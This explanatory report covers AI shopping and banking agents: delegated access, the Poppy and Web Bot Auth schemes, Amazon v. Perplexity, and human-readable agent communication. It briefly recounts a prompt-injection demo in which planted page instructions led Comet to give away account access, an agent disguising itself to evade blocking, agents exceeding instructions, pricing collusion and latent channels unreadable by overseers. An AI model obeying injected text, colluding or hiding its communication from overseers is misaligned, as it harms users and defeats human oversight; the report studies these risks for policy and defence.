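| Account | Customer 88213 | Customer 88213 |
| Who acted | Customer 88213 | Agent from agent-operator.example, for customer 88213 |
| Means of access | Password and one-time code | Access token 5521 |
| Permission | Everything the customer can do | See balances; make payments up to $500 |
| Approval | None beyond the login | Customer's phone, 10:41 |
| Action | $400 to plumber, 10:42 | $400 to plumber, 10:42 |

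If the customer later disputes the payment, the password entry suggests that she made it herself. The delegated entry shows that an agent made it, within a limit she had set and after someone approved it on her phone. If several customers complain about the same agent, the bank can find all of its payments and cancel its tokens. With only password entries, the bank would have to guess which sessions belonged to the agent. It would have to guess even if the agent never saw the password, as Meta (2026) says of Muse, because the bank would still receive an ordinary login.

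The $500 limit and the approval by phone require extensions to basic OAuth. Descope's product uses two of these, according to Help Net Security. Rich Authorization Requests allow detailed permissions, such as letting a shopping agent place orders but not touch the payment methods on the account. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication lets the customer approve an action from another device. If an agent finds a flight overnight, it can hold the fare and send the customer the airline, times and total to approve in the morning.

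*Agent Auth Protocol* points out that under ordinary OAuth, agents often share their application's credentials, so the server can't identify which agent made a call or give one agent read access and another write access. In the bank's log, the token would identify the customer and the operator. But if the customer ran two of that operator's agents, one for bills and one for shopping, the entry might not show which one had paid the plumber.

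### How Poppy combines the two

Poppy combines proof of the agent's identity with delegated access. Meta and Sierra announced it on 6 October 2026 and published draft 0.1 three days later.

An agent begins a visit by fetching a file called poppy.json from a fixed location on the company's website. The file lists the ways to sign in and the routes the company offers. In an example on the project's website, a fictional agent called Atlas uses the file to return a jacket. Atlas also checks that the company's sign-in server lists the shop's domain, which should stop a faulty or malicious file from pairing the shop with an unrelated server.

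The agent then opens a session as a guest. *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026) describes software that implements the draft for both agents and companies. The agent identifies itself with a signed statement, and each company receives a different identifier for the user, so two companies can't use the identifiers to discover that they have the same customer.

When a task involves an account, the customer normally signs in on the company's own page and chooses what access to grant. A company may also let the agent sign in with the customer's email address and password. Poppy therefore doesn't end password sharing, but the company would know that an agent was using the password, and it can give less access to agents that sign in this way.

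Poppy also protects the session against theft. Anyone who holds an ordinary OAuth token can use it, but a Poppy token works only with the agent's private key, so a thief who copied only the token from a log could not use it. The agent signs a fresh proof for each request, and the company checks that the proof comes from the right key. This method is called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP).

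If the company has agents use its web pages, the agent's browser proves which session it belongs to, and the company applies the permissions the customer set to each page. For instance, an agent with read-only access could open the same order page as the customer, but the shop could refuse the request if the agent clicked the return button. A company that sends agents only to an API or to its own agent is using Poppy to run something closer to a separate channel.

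### Version 1.0 and its backers

According to poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), an independent tracker, draft 0.1 let the customer choose only between read-only and write access. Version 1.0 seems to allow finer choices. PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, reproduces an example from the specification with separate permissions for seeing orders, changing orders, managing saved addresses and using the website while signed in. The company can also warn that some changes are irreversible.

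Sierra announced version 1.0 on 13 November, although the protocol's changelog gives the 14th. Sierra said that every Shopify shop publishes a Poppy file automatically and that Muse looks for one on every site it visits. But when PyTorchKR checked three Shopify shops and the financial company Mercury on 17 November, all four files still used version 0.4. The two versions are incompatible, so an agent that supported only 1.0 could not have used any of them. The sample is tiny, but it shows that a Poppy file did not yet guarantee that a shop would work with every Poppy agent.

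The launch partners included Genesys, Instinct, NiCE, Rocket, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI, Visa and 33 others joined as design partners a few days later, and Sierra counted more than a hundred by mid-November. A design partner may not yet have a working service. HealthEx (2026), which joined on 13 November to help adapt Poppy to healthcare, expected only to begin testing its first uses later in the year.

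Sierra named three companies as already putting Poppy to use, but they had got very different distances:

- Mercury lets agents check balances, sort spending and request transfers, which go through only after they pass the account's approval rules.
- Turkish Airlines lets them look up fares and retrieve bookings. It was still working on a way to complete a purchase without leaving the conversation.
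- Synchrony, a consumer lender, was only exploring how agents might take its financing into account when they look for products. PyTorchKR reasonably counts this as a plan and not a launch.

PyTorchKR's list of launch companies does not include Google, Anthropic, Amazon or JPMorgan Chase. Amazon and JPMorgan Chase instead blocked Muse that autumn, according to Help Net Security. Poppy's success with consumers may depend on companies like these, because an agent that works at thousands of small shops but not at its user's bank or largest retailer will still need another way to access those services.

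### Two neighbouring schemes

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, applies signed requests to shopping. Visa developed it with Cloudflare, building on the same standard as Web Bot Auth. The signature shows whether an agent is browsing or paying, and the agent can also send information that helps the shop recognise a returning customer and take payment. The main difference is that shops check signatures against the keys of agents that Visa has approved, whereas anyone can publish a key for Web Bot Auth. This gives shops more assurance, but agent operators need a payment company's approval. The scheme is also narrower than Poppy, because it covers buying but not later tasks such as returning the goods.

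Huang, Narajala and colleagues proposed the Agent Name Service in 2025. It borrows from the Domain Name System, which turns website names into network addresses. An agent's name would include its provider, capability and version, and a registry would return its address and a certificate for checking its identity. A customer's agent could use this to find a shop's returns agent and confirm that it had reached the real one. Web Bot Auth instead helps the shop check the identity of the agent contacting it, but neither scheme records whether the customer wanted to make a return.

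### Stolen keys

Anyone who steals an operator's private key can pose as any agent that uses it. Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a stolen key immediately. The operator can remove the key from its directory, but services will accept it until they refresh their copies. In the draft's sample directory, a copy stays valid for a day. If an operator removed a stolen key at noon, a shop that had fetched the directory at 11 a.m. might accept forged requests until 11 a.m. the next day.

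Meunier and Major reply that services should support rapid key replacement and watch for suspicious patterns, and that operators should keep signatures short-lived. Short lifetimes help against someone who has copied a signature, but they do little against someone who has stolen the key and can make new signatures. A service could block the operator's address immediately, but that would also shut out the operator's legitimate agents.

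Delegation limits the damage from a stolen key. A forged signature may get a thief better treatment as a visitor, but it doesn't give access to anyone's account. To access accounts through Poppy, the thief would need customers' tokens as well as the key. This protection fails if an attacker breaks into the system that stores both the key and the tokens.

### Permissions that are too broad

An agent with a verified identity can still have more access than its task requires. In the example from Poppy 1.0, a single permission covers exchanging items, returning them and changing bookings. A customer who grants it so that an agent can return one pair of shoes also lets the agent return everything else she has bought. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) find that companies still struggle to give agents only the access they need and to verify that they have done so. They propose OpenPort, a gateway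 where an agent's authorisation determines which tools it can discover.

Supporters of delegation can answer that a password grants more than any of these permissions, and that customers can approve important actions individually. In the software that Charles describes, a company can propose an action, such as a refund of a stated amount, and the customer approves that exact version. If the company changed the terms, it would need a new approval. But signed approvals and payments tied to them were still on Poppy's roadmap when version 1.0 came out. Frequent approval requests would also take up some of the time the agent is meant to save, and customers may stop reading them.

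### Too many standards

Other schemes already exist alongside Web Bot Auth, Poppy and Visa's protocol. Help Net Security's *Proof’s x401 establishes an open protocol for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026) describes a protocol that lets a service request proof about the person behind an agent, such as a verified identity or age. *How auth.md Standardises Agent Signup* (martyn, 2026) explains a file with instructions for agents to register with an API on a user's behalf. If services choose different schemes, an agent may need to support all of them, and small shops may not adopt any.

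Supporters reply that many of these schemes do different jobs. Proof, the company that launched x401, presents it as a complement to x402, a protocol for agent payments. The schemes also share components. For example, Poppy and auth.md both build on OAuth, and Web Bot Auth can find an operator's keys through the same kind of metadata document that Poppy uses to identify agents.

That makes the schemes easier to combine, but they still overlap. With both Poppy and auth.md, a company publishes a file that directs agents to a way of getting access, and an agent that understands one can't necessarily use the other. Shopify can do this work for its merchants, but a shop that runs its own website has to keep up with the changes itself or pay a company such as Descope to do it.

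## The case that an agent may act as its user, without a separate entrance

Agent channels and signed requests are both based on the idea that a service ought to know when software is acting for a customer. Some AI companies and defenders of the open web disagree. They see an agent as a tool, much like a browser, and think people should be able to use it for anything they could do by hand, without asking the service first or telling it which tool they chose.

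Perplexity, an AI search company, made this argument in August 2025, after Cloudflare accused it of using disguised software to reach websites that had tried to keep it out. *Agents or Bots* (2025), Perplexity's reply, argues that a crawler visits millions of pages to fill a database, while Perplexity's assistant fetches a page only because someone has asked a question, such as what reviewers think of a new restaurant. Perplexity compared this to a human assistant looking something up. It also argued that if websites could treat every automated tool that serves a user as suspect, they could do the same to email programs and browsers.

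Perplexity also said that Cloudflare had blamed it for three to six million requests a day from BrowserBase, a company that rents out browsers. Perplexity put its own use of BrowserBase at under 45,000 requests a day. Montti, writing in Search Engine Journal, thought Perplexity made a strong case that Cloudflare was blocking legitimate traffic. But if Cloudflare did confuse the two companies, that is also an argument for signed requests, which would have shown whose traffic it was.

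As a precedent, Perplexity cites Google's policy of generally ignoring robots.txt when a user has asked for a page. However, Google labels these visits and publishes the IP addresses they come from, so a site can still block Google-Agent.

### Access without anonymity

This view combines two claims, and Google's practice shows that one can hold without the other. The first is that people have a right to send an agent wherever they may go themselves. The second is that they have a right to do so without the service learning that an agent is there.

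Perplexity's comparison with a human assistant is a much better argument for letting an agent use a service than for letting it do so without identifying itself. An assistant who phones a bank for her employer would normally have to give her own name, and the bank might want to hear from the employer before telling her anything.

The best argument for anonymity comes from the history of browsers. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, by a technologist who used to work at Mozilla, describes an old disagreement about who controls what people see on the web. Site owners want browsers to display pages exactly as designed, but users want to block advertisements, translate text or hear it through a screen reader, and they have never needed a site's permission to do so. A rule that every tool must identify itself would also cause problems outside AI. For example, a shop could learn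 which of its customers are blind because their screen readers would have to identify themselves.

Browsers have also identified themselves imprecisely for decades. Some sites withhold features from browsers they don't recognise, so browser makers copy each other's names. Chrome's user-agent string mentions Mozilla and Safari, and Vivaldi and Brave often send Chrome's string. Educated Guesswork therefore sees nothing unusual in Perplexity's browser, Comet, identifying itself as Chrome.

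That answers only part of the complaint. If a customer's Vivaldi browser identifies itself as Chrome, the shop is wrong only about the brand of browser. If Comet's agent does the same, the shop also wrongly assumes that a person is choosing what to click.

### The argument from exclusion

The practical argument for anonymity is that a service can easily block an agent that identifies itself, and may want to for reasons unrelated to safety. Many Amazon searches return products that sellers have paid to promote. An agent can skip these and rank everything by what its user wants. Perplexity says Amazon sued it because agents "don’t have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising", according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

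A service may also have its own assistant to protect. Amazon, for example, has two AI shopping tools, Alexa for Shopping and Buy for Me. It offers outside developers an API through its affiliate programme, but Educated Guesswork points out that the terms forbid apps that imitate Amazon's own shopping app. Customers therefore have few ways to shop at Amazon through other software with Amazon's consent.

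Critics of identification also worry about who decides which agents are trustworthy. Perplexity warns of a "two-tiered internet" in which people's access depends on whether infrastructure companies have approved their tools. Educated Guesswork raises a similar objection to Web Environment Integrity, a proposal for browsers to prove to websites what software they are running, because sites could then refuse software that users had chosen.

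This objection is strongest against schemes such as Visa's, which admit only approved agents. It is weaker against Web Bot Auth, which is open to any operator. But if most shops let Cloudflare decide whom to trust, a new operator may need Cloudflare's approval in practice.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The first big legal test of these arguments concerned Comet, Perplexity's browser. Comet runs on the user's computer and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks for something on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. The browser then requests the next page from Amazon, as any browser would.

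Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its shop. In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) said that it noticed Comet's agent in the shop in early August, posing as Google Chrome, and that Perplexity refused a request to make the agent act transparently. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the agent. Both sides therefore understood that Amazon would use the label to block the agent, which is the situation the argument from exclusion describes.

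Amazon sued in November 2025, mainly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law, which makes it an offence to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Amazon complained that Comet's agent hid its identity, exposed customers' data to attackers and gave customers a worse shopping experience.

In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction barring the agent from Amazon while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that an agent might therefore break the law even when the user had agreed to everything it did. The law also requires a loss of at least $5,000, and the judge counted toward that loss the hours Amazon's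 staff had spent building tools to detect and block Comet. She had earlier indicated that the decision was close. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended her order during the appeal.

On 4 August a three-judge panel overturned it. Judge Milan Smith wrote the opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026). The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and he reasoned that the Assistant is a tool, not a person. Perplexity is legally a person, but its servers never contacted Amazon's, so it was the user who accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help. A similar claim under California law failed for the same reason.

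At the hearing, Amazon's lawyer had argued that if someone cut the Assistant's connection to Perplexity, all the shopping would stop, so the user could not be acting alone. Educated Guesswork replies that this is only a result of how the Assistant was built, since Perplexity could put a smaller AI model on the user's computer and the agent would keep working. But the post also points out that a browser's maker could send the browser instructions that no user had asked for. The origin of the web traffic therefore doesn't settle who is in charge. Smith allowed that Perplexity might count as accessing Amazon if different evidence showed it had enough control over the Assistant.

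The reasoning may also apply less well to other agents. OpenAI's Dots browse from cloud computers, so their requests don't come from a machine in the user's home. A court might find it harder to say that only the user had entered the shop.

The judges decided the appeal on access, so they did not rule on authorisation. It is still undecided whether a customer's permission is enough when the service itself has refused permission, and a right of access depends on the answer. The ruling also did not recognise a right to stay unidentified. The judges added that Amazon could still regulate access through the terms of service its customers accept, and that Perplexity might be liable under other laws.

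The judges rejected Amazon's reading of the law partly because they worried it might make customers accomplices to a crime. But if the customer is the one who accesses Amazon, customers could be more exposed, because Amazon could try suing them instead. Eric Goldman, a law professor, raises this possibility in comments on McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. He sees problems either way. If every site's terms were enforceable against people's software, people could face legal trouble for ordinary errands. But Amazon had made its wishes clear, and sites need some power to keep out hostile visitors.

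Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, according to *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* (Konnath, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The August ruling ended Amazon's temporary ban and sent the case back to the district court, where Amazon may still win the lawsuit.

### Gates up or gates down

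If a court does reach the question of authorisation, it will have to apply *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The Court held that he had not broken the CFAA, because the law covers entering parts of a computer that are off limits, not misusing parts a person may enter. It described this as a "gates-up-or-down" question of whether someone can enter a system, or a certain area of it.

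The Court did not decide whether only technical barriers, such as a password, count as gates, or whether a rule in a contract or policy can count too. If only technical barriers count, the ban on unauthorised agents in Amazon's Conditions of Use is not a gate. The login page is a gate, but it opens for anyone with the right password, including an agent that received the password from the customer and does not identify itself.

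Amazon would then need a barrier that blocks agents but admits people, which requires telling them apart. An accurate user-agent string or a signed request would make this simple. An agent that bypasses a barrier meant specifically for agents looks much more like an intruder than one that ignores a clause in the terms of service, so identification affects an operator's legal position as well as its chances of getting access. This gives operators another reason not to label their agents.

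It also explains why Amazon and Perplexity disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed the Assistant's user-agent string after Amazon first blocked the Assistant. The appeals court noted the dispute without resolving it. Smith cited *Van Buren* only on the meaning of "access" and did not apply the gates test.

A direct warning may be enough to make further access unauthorized. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook after Facebook had told it in a letter to stop. Users had agreed to the messages, much as Comet's users agree to its shopping. But the court assumed that the company had accessed Facebook's computers, the point on which Amazon lost, and it ruled five years before *Van Buren*.

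### Amazon blocks Muse

Less than two weeks after the rehearing decision, Amazon blocked Meta's Muse without needing to win in court. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reported that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove Amazon's site from the assistant. Meta refused, according to TechCentral.ie's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent*. Muse users who tried to shop there then saw a message saying that an "unauthorized AI agent" violated the conditions they had accepted.

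Amazon objected that Muse did not identify itself, that it could open customers' account pages and order histories, and that it appeared to capture and store their login details. Meta had already said that Muse uses passwords and payment methods without seeing them. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* adds that a monitoring agent called Sentinel approves anything Muse sends online. These safeguards address some of the concern about passwords, but not the complaint that Muse doesn't identify itself.

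Amazon asks for more than identification. Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site* quotes a spokesperson as saying that outside shopping applications should "operate openly" and respect a service's decision on whether to take part. Amazon could therefore still refuse Muse even if it identified itself on every visit. Amazon says it follows the same rule when its Buy for Me tool shops on other companies' sites, since the tool identifies itself and lets brands opt out. That is consistent, although Amazon has less to lose from refusing agents than many shops do. TechCentral.ie expects the block to have little effect on Amazon's sales, because few people buy through agents yet.

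The dispute supports the prediction that some services will refuse agents whether or not they identify themselves. It doesn't prove why they refuse, because Amazon has both commercial reasons and plausible security reasons to block Muse, and either could explain the block. An agent also can't guarantee access by failing to identify itself, since Amazon found and blocked one that hadn't. Within weeks Meta was helping to launch Poppy as an alternative to this kind of blocking.

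### The banks

In October, several large banks also set limits on customer-directed AI agents. The table draws on National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*.

| Bank | May an agent log in with the customer's password? | What the bank allows or plans |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | No | Agents can read balances and other data through approved providers, but can't move money or pay bills |
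| Citigroup | No | Limited read-only access through certain approved providers |
| Charles Schwab | No | It is building connections that let agents read information but not move money |
| Wells Fargo | Yes, at the customer's own risk | The bank can limit or end an agent's access at any time |

JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told analysts that the bank did not want "rogue agents, and it could be thousands of them", according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. Morgan Stanley also began blocking agents, although it said it had seen no rogue ones on its platforms. Bank of America restricted them too, and its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wants a person to approve any money leaving an account, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*.

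The banks also have commercial reasons. The National Law Review cites a warning from Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, that agents could move money out of checking accounts, which pay about 0.1% interest, into alternatives paying 3.3% to 5%. On a balance of $10,000, the customer would earn $330 to $500 a year instead of $10. One estimate is that this could cost banks $47 billion a year. JPMorgan is testing its own tool, Smart Cash, for moving customers' money to where it earns more, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts*.

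Read-only access fits both explanations. It stops a hijacked agent from emptying an account, but also stops a well-behaved one from moving savings to an account with a better rate. If safety is the main concern, the banks should eventually let identified agents make small transfers that the customer has approved. Schwab's planned connections won't allow this, and JPMorgan has given no date for letting agents act directly in accounts.

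The banks' contracts also seem inconsistent with their policy on access. Under terms that take effect in January 2027, JPMorgan will treat an agent's instructions as the customer's own if the customer gave the agent access. Wells Fargo's terms say that customers have authorised every transaction their agents start. Both banks therefore treat an agent as its user when deciding who bears a loss, but JPMorgan refuses to do so when deciding who may log in. However, people who say that an agent is merely its user's tool can't easily object to these terms, because if the agent counts as the customer when it logs in, it is hard to argue that it is somebody else when it sends money to the wrong person.

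### Why services say they need to know

Services have a serious reply to the argument for anonymity. As in the example of the plumber's payment, an agent with the customer's password can do everything she can in her account, and the bank logs the agent's mistakes under her name. Password sharing also weakens other safeguards. A second check, such as a code sent to her phone, no longer shows that she is present if she passes the code to an agent.

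Stored passwords give thieves another target, and the bank cannot control how an agent operator protects them. The National Law Review also reports that criminals are already running "fake agent" phishing campaigns against retail and payment systems. It says the banks are also concerned about automated refund fraud and agents that exceed their spending limits.

Unlabelled agents also make it harder to spot ordinary break-ins. A bank could once treat sudden software-like activity in a customer's account as a sign of a stolen password. Now the customer may be using an agent. The bank could stop a legitimate bill payment by blocking the session, or let a thief continue by ignoring it. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* says that lenders may struggle to tell an agent from the account holder.

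It is less clear how much harm this has done. According to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*, a banking source told Reuters that banks usually spot and block transactions by agents using customers' passwords. Banks can't count the agents they miss, so this may be true only of the ones they notice. Axios reported that some agents had phoned call centres or seemed to go beyond their instructions. Neither Reuters nor Axios confirmed that any customer had lost money this way.

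Amazon's evidence was thin too. The appeals court found that only one of the security risks its expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. Perplexity said that it had fixed the risks and that the expert had been unable to reproduce them fully. The underlying weakness is real, though. Educated Guesswork describes a demonstration by Brave in which a user asked Comet to summarise a page on the forum Reddit. Instructions planted on the page led the agent to give the attacker access to the user's Perplexity account and email.

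Identifying Comet to Reddit or the email service wouldn't have stopped that attack. A label would be more useful afterwards, because the email service could see which accounts the same agent had opened and suspend its access. Educated Guesswork is right that other browser flaws can do as much damage, and that ordinary card fraud is often easier. But that argument is about how much extra risk agents bring, and it doesn't help services resolve a disputed payment.

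### Identification with a right to enter

One compromise would require agents to identify themselves and services to admit those that do, unless a service has a good security reason to refuse. This would address the main fear behind the argument from exclusion, but it would need a rule that services couldn't override in their own terms of service.

In October 2024 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule, known as Section 1033, that contains part of this idea. It would have required banks to share account data with third parties that their customers had authorised, through a proper software interface and without charging fees. The rule was meant to replace the practice of third parties logging in with customers' passwords.

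The rule has never taken effect for the largest banks. Trade groups sued on the day it came out, a federal court in Kentucky blocked enforcement, and the compliance date of 1 April 2026 passed. In August 2026 the bureau sent a revised proposal to the White House office that reviews regulations. The bureau has yet to settle whether banks may charge for access and who counts as a customer's authorised representative. According to the National Law Review, if the final rule confirms such an interface and allows reasonable fees, banks would have the legal basis and a financial incentive to admit agents through it.

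Fees could bring back part of the exclusion problem, since a bank could set a price that only large operators can afford. The rule also concerns account data, so it wouldn't by itself let an agent move savings or pay a bill. Because it applies only to finance, Amazon could still turn away a shopping agent that had correctly identified itself.

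## The case for keeping agent-to-agent communication readable by people

Some researchers and technologists argue that people can oversee agents' dealings with each other only if they can read the messages. They would therefore limit channels that are closed to people and messages in forms that people can't read.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that monitoring agents' communication and restricting it to natural language could help prevent collusion, meaning unwanted cooperation between AI systems. For example, two companies' pricing agents might agree to keep prices high. The report gives the suggestion a single sentence before discussing its weaknesses. It also states that its several dozen authors don't all endorse every claim, so the long list of names doesn't show wide support for a restriction. Alan Chan, the second author, also led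 the work on agent channels described earlier. Separate channels and readable messages fit together well, since a shop could open a marked entrance for agents and accept only messages that its staff can read.

In an interview, Noema's *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said that some people expect agents to develop their own language, and asked whether the response should be to "literally unplug the computer". He was firmer in a TED interview recorded on 11 April 2025, *The AI Revolution Is Underhyped* (2025). According to the transcript in Coconote's *Eric Schmidt's Insights on AI Development*, he imagined a room of agents, one of which decides that a computer language would be more efficient than a human one. "The correct answer is unplug you," he said, because nobody would know whether the agents were doing something terrible or something amazing.

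In the same interview, Schmidt said that agents typically speak English to each other. Supporters of readability therefore mostly want to keep something that agents based on language models already have, whereas supporters of agent channels and signed requests want companies to build something new. Supporters of readability worry that it could be lost. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, includes communication that "drifts beyond human legibility" among the failures it examines.

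### One task in A2A

Agents can exchange messages in many ways, including on forums such as Moltbook, but A2A is the protocol with the most support among businesses. Dey and Viradecha report that more than 150 organisations support it. They also report that version 1.0 came out in April 2026 and that Google has handed the protocol to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects.

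Suppose the customer's agent uses A2A to return the shoes through the shop's returns agent. It first fetches the returns agent's public description, called an agent card, which lists what that agent can do, where to send requests, how to sign in and which formats it accepts.

The customer's agent then sends a message saying that the shoes from order 4417 are too small and the customer wants a refund. The shop's software opens a task with its own ID and marks it as submitted, then as working. If the returns agent needs a photograph, it changes the status to "input required", and the customer's agent sends one under the same ID. If the task takes days, the customer's agent can check the status now and then or give the shop an address for notifications. Finally, the returns agent marks the task as completed and delivers a postage label and a refund record. A2A calls the result of a task an artifact.

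| Step | What the customer's agent operator can log | What the shop can log |
|---|---|---|
| Agent card | The copy its agent fetched | The visit, and every version of the card |
| Request | The message, and the customer's instruction behind it | The message, and the account it concerns |
| Status updates | Each update, and its agent's replies | Each update, and the work behind it |
| Result | The label and the refund record | The same, and the change in its order system |

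Outsiders normally see very little because the messages travel over an encrypted connection. The model vendors may have copies, since each agent's model has to process what the other agent sent. The customer gets a record only if the operator offers one.

Even the two logs together can leave gaps. A2A lets agents from different companies cooperate without revealing their internal workings, so the customer's operator might see a task marked "working" for ten minutes and never learn that the returns agent spent the time negotiating with a courier's agent. A2A also doesn't require plain language. A message can contain text, structured data or a file of any type, so two agents could follow the protocol while exchanging files that no person can read.

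### The same message in four forms

The table shows how the message about the shoes might look in four forms, from the most readable to the least.

| Form | The message | What a person needs to understand it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language | The shoes are a size too small. The customer wore them once, indoors, and wants a refund. | English |
| Structured data | `order: 4417, reason: too_small, worn: once_indoors, remedy: refund` | English, and a little patience |
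| Compressed code | `4417-07-1-R` | The key to the code, which explains that 07 means "too small" |
| Internal states | `0.0137, -1.2054, 0.4419` and perhaps a million more numbers | There is no key |

Structured data may suit routine checks better than plain language, even though plain language is easier for people to read. If agents send refund amounts in a labelled field, a shop can catch every refund above $200 with one line of software. If they send paragraphs, somebody has to read them or trust another AI model to do it. Plain language is more useful when a person wants to know why an agent did something.

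Compressed codes are harder to read but no more mysterious, provided someone keeps the key. Internal states are a different matter.

### Exchanging a model's internal states

A language model splits text into tokens and turns each one into long lists of numbers, which it transforms layer by layer. It keeps some of these numbers in a key-value (KV) cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess all the earlier text for each new token. Normally, the sending agent's model writes a message one token at a time, and the receiving agent's model reads it and builds its own cache.

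Researchers have tried having agents pass numbers from inside the model directly to each other instead of writing text. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes some systems that send weighted averages of the numbers that stand for words, others that send numbers from the model's layers, and others that send all or part of the KV cache.

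In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) trained a separate network to translate one model's KV cache for another model and merge it with the second model's own. Sharing the cache this way was about 3.1% to 5.4% more accurate than exchanging text across four question-answering benchmarks and, on average, 2.5 times as fast. In a test with two very small models, exchanging text took 1,596 milliseconds per question, including 1,312 for the sending model to write about 80 tokens of advice. Sharing the cache took 445 milliseconds.

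A person checking the text version could read those 80 tokens, or roughly 60 words. In the other version, she would find about a million numbers between the question and the answer, by a rough calculation from the sending model's dimensions. That version saves just over a second, which hardly matters to someone returning shoes, but a job that required a thousand such messages in sequence would finish about 19 minutes sooner.

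Later work has tried to make the method more practical. Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026), in *Latent Cache Flow*, point out that Cache-to-Cache needs both models to have read the same text, which is rarely true of two agents with different jobs. Their system sends a summary of what the receiver doesn't already know, and in early experiments it was 8.5 times as fast as text. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes LatentMAS, whose agents collaborate "entirely within latent space", passing internal states instead of written messages.

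The numbers that models exchange through LatentMAS can convey specific information. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) gave the sending model four invented pairs of names and code words. They then asked the receiving model, which hadn't seen the pairs, which name went with a particular code word. With LatentMAS, one model answered all 1,500 questions correctly. When the sender had read irrelevant pairs instead, the receiver got about a quarter right, as it would by guessing.

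The results were different on ordinary benchmarks, where the receiver could work out the answer alone. In tests on Qwen3 models, giving the receiver a cache from another question changed its accuracy by less than 2.8 percentage points, if at all. Cheng and colleagues chose that threshold because it matches the gain over text that LatentMAS's developers reported. On medical exam questions, a blank cache lowered the receiver's accuracy by 14.7 points, but a cache from the wrong question lowered it by only 0.4. The receiver seemed to need a cache of the right general kind, whatever it was about. Cheng and colleagues also found no sign that Cache-to-Cache passed on private information, which fits Rossi and colleagues' point that the method works only when both models have processed the same text.

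When Cheng and colleagues deliberately mixed up the caches in the code-word test, about 64% of the receiver's answers matched the wrong sender's information. A supervisor could have spotted the mix-up in written messages by reading one line, but the researchers needed thousands of controlled trials to establish whether a message sent as a cache had any relevant content.

A customer's agent is unlikely to communicate with a shop this way soon. Cheng and colleagues note that the two models must be compatible or have a trained translator between them. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of these methods, adds that passing one model's internal states into another requires access to the internals of both, which is routine only for models that anyone can download. The survey is broadly favourable, but it recommends internal states over text only when the agents are closely linked, language is the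 main overhead, and developers can interpret the channel well enough to find faults. The last condition is a weaker form of the demand for readability.

### Facebook's bots and GibberLink

Two popular stories have given the impression that agents already invent secret languages. Neither of them shows this.

In June 2017 Mike Lewis and colleagues, most of them at Facebook, published *Deal or No Deal?*, a study of bots that negotiated over how to divide a few books, hats and balls. The researchers trained the bots on negotiations between people, then let them practise with each other and rewarded them for good deals. When both bots kept learning, their English broke down into repetition such as "balls have zero to me to me to me". The reward depended on the deal, so the bots had no incentive to keep their sentences readable. The researchers wanted bots that could negotiate with people, so they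 let only one bot learn at a time, which kept the conversation closer to English.

Within weeks, news outlets were reporting that Facebook had shut down an AI system after it invented its own language. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called the coverage clickbait and irresponsible, and said that changing the settings of an experiment is not the same as unplugging an AI. The study showed that training bots for results alone can make their language drift away from what people understand, and that developers can prevent this by changing how they train the bots. It didn't show that the bots were hiding anything, or that their broken English was an efficient code.

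Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko developed GibberLink at a London hackathon in February 2025. In their video, an AI agent phones a hotel about a wedding and reaches another AI agent. Once they recognise each other as AI agents, they switch from speech to bursts of electronic tones. The developers had told the agents to do this, though many viewers took it for a spontaneous private language. The tones came from ggwave, an existing free program that encodes text as sound. They carried ordinary English sentences, which the video displayed on screen, and anyone with ggwave could have decoded them from a recording.

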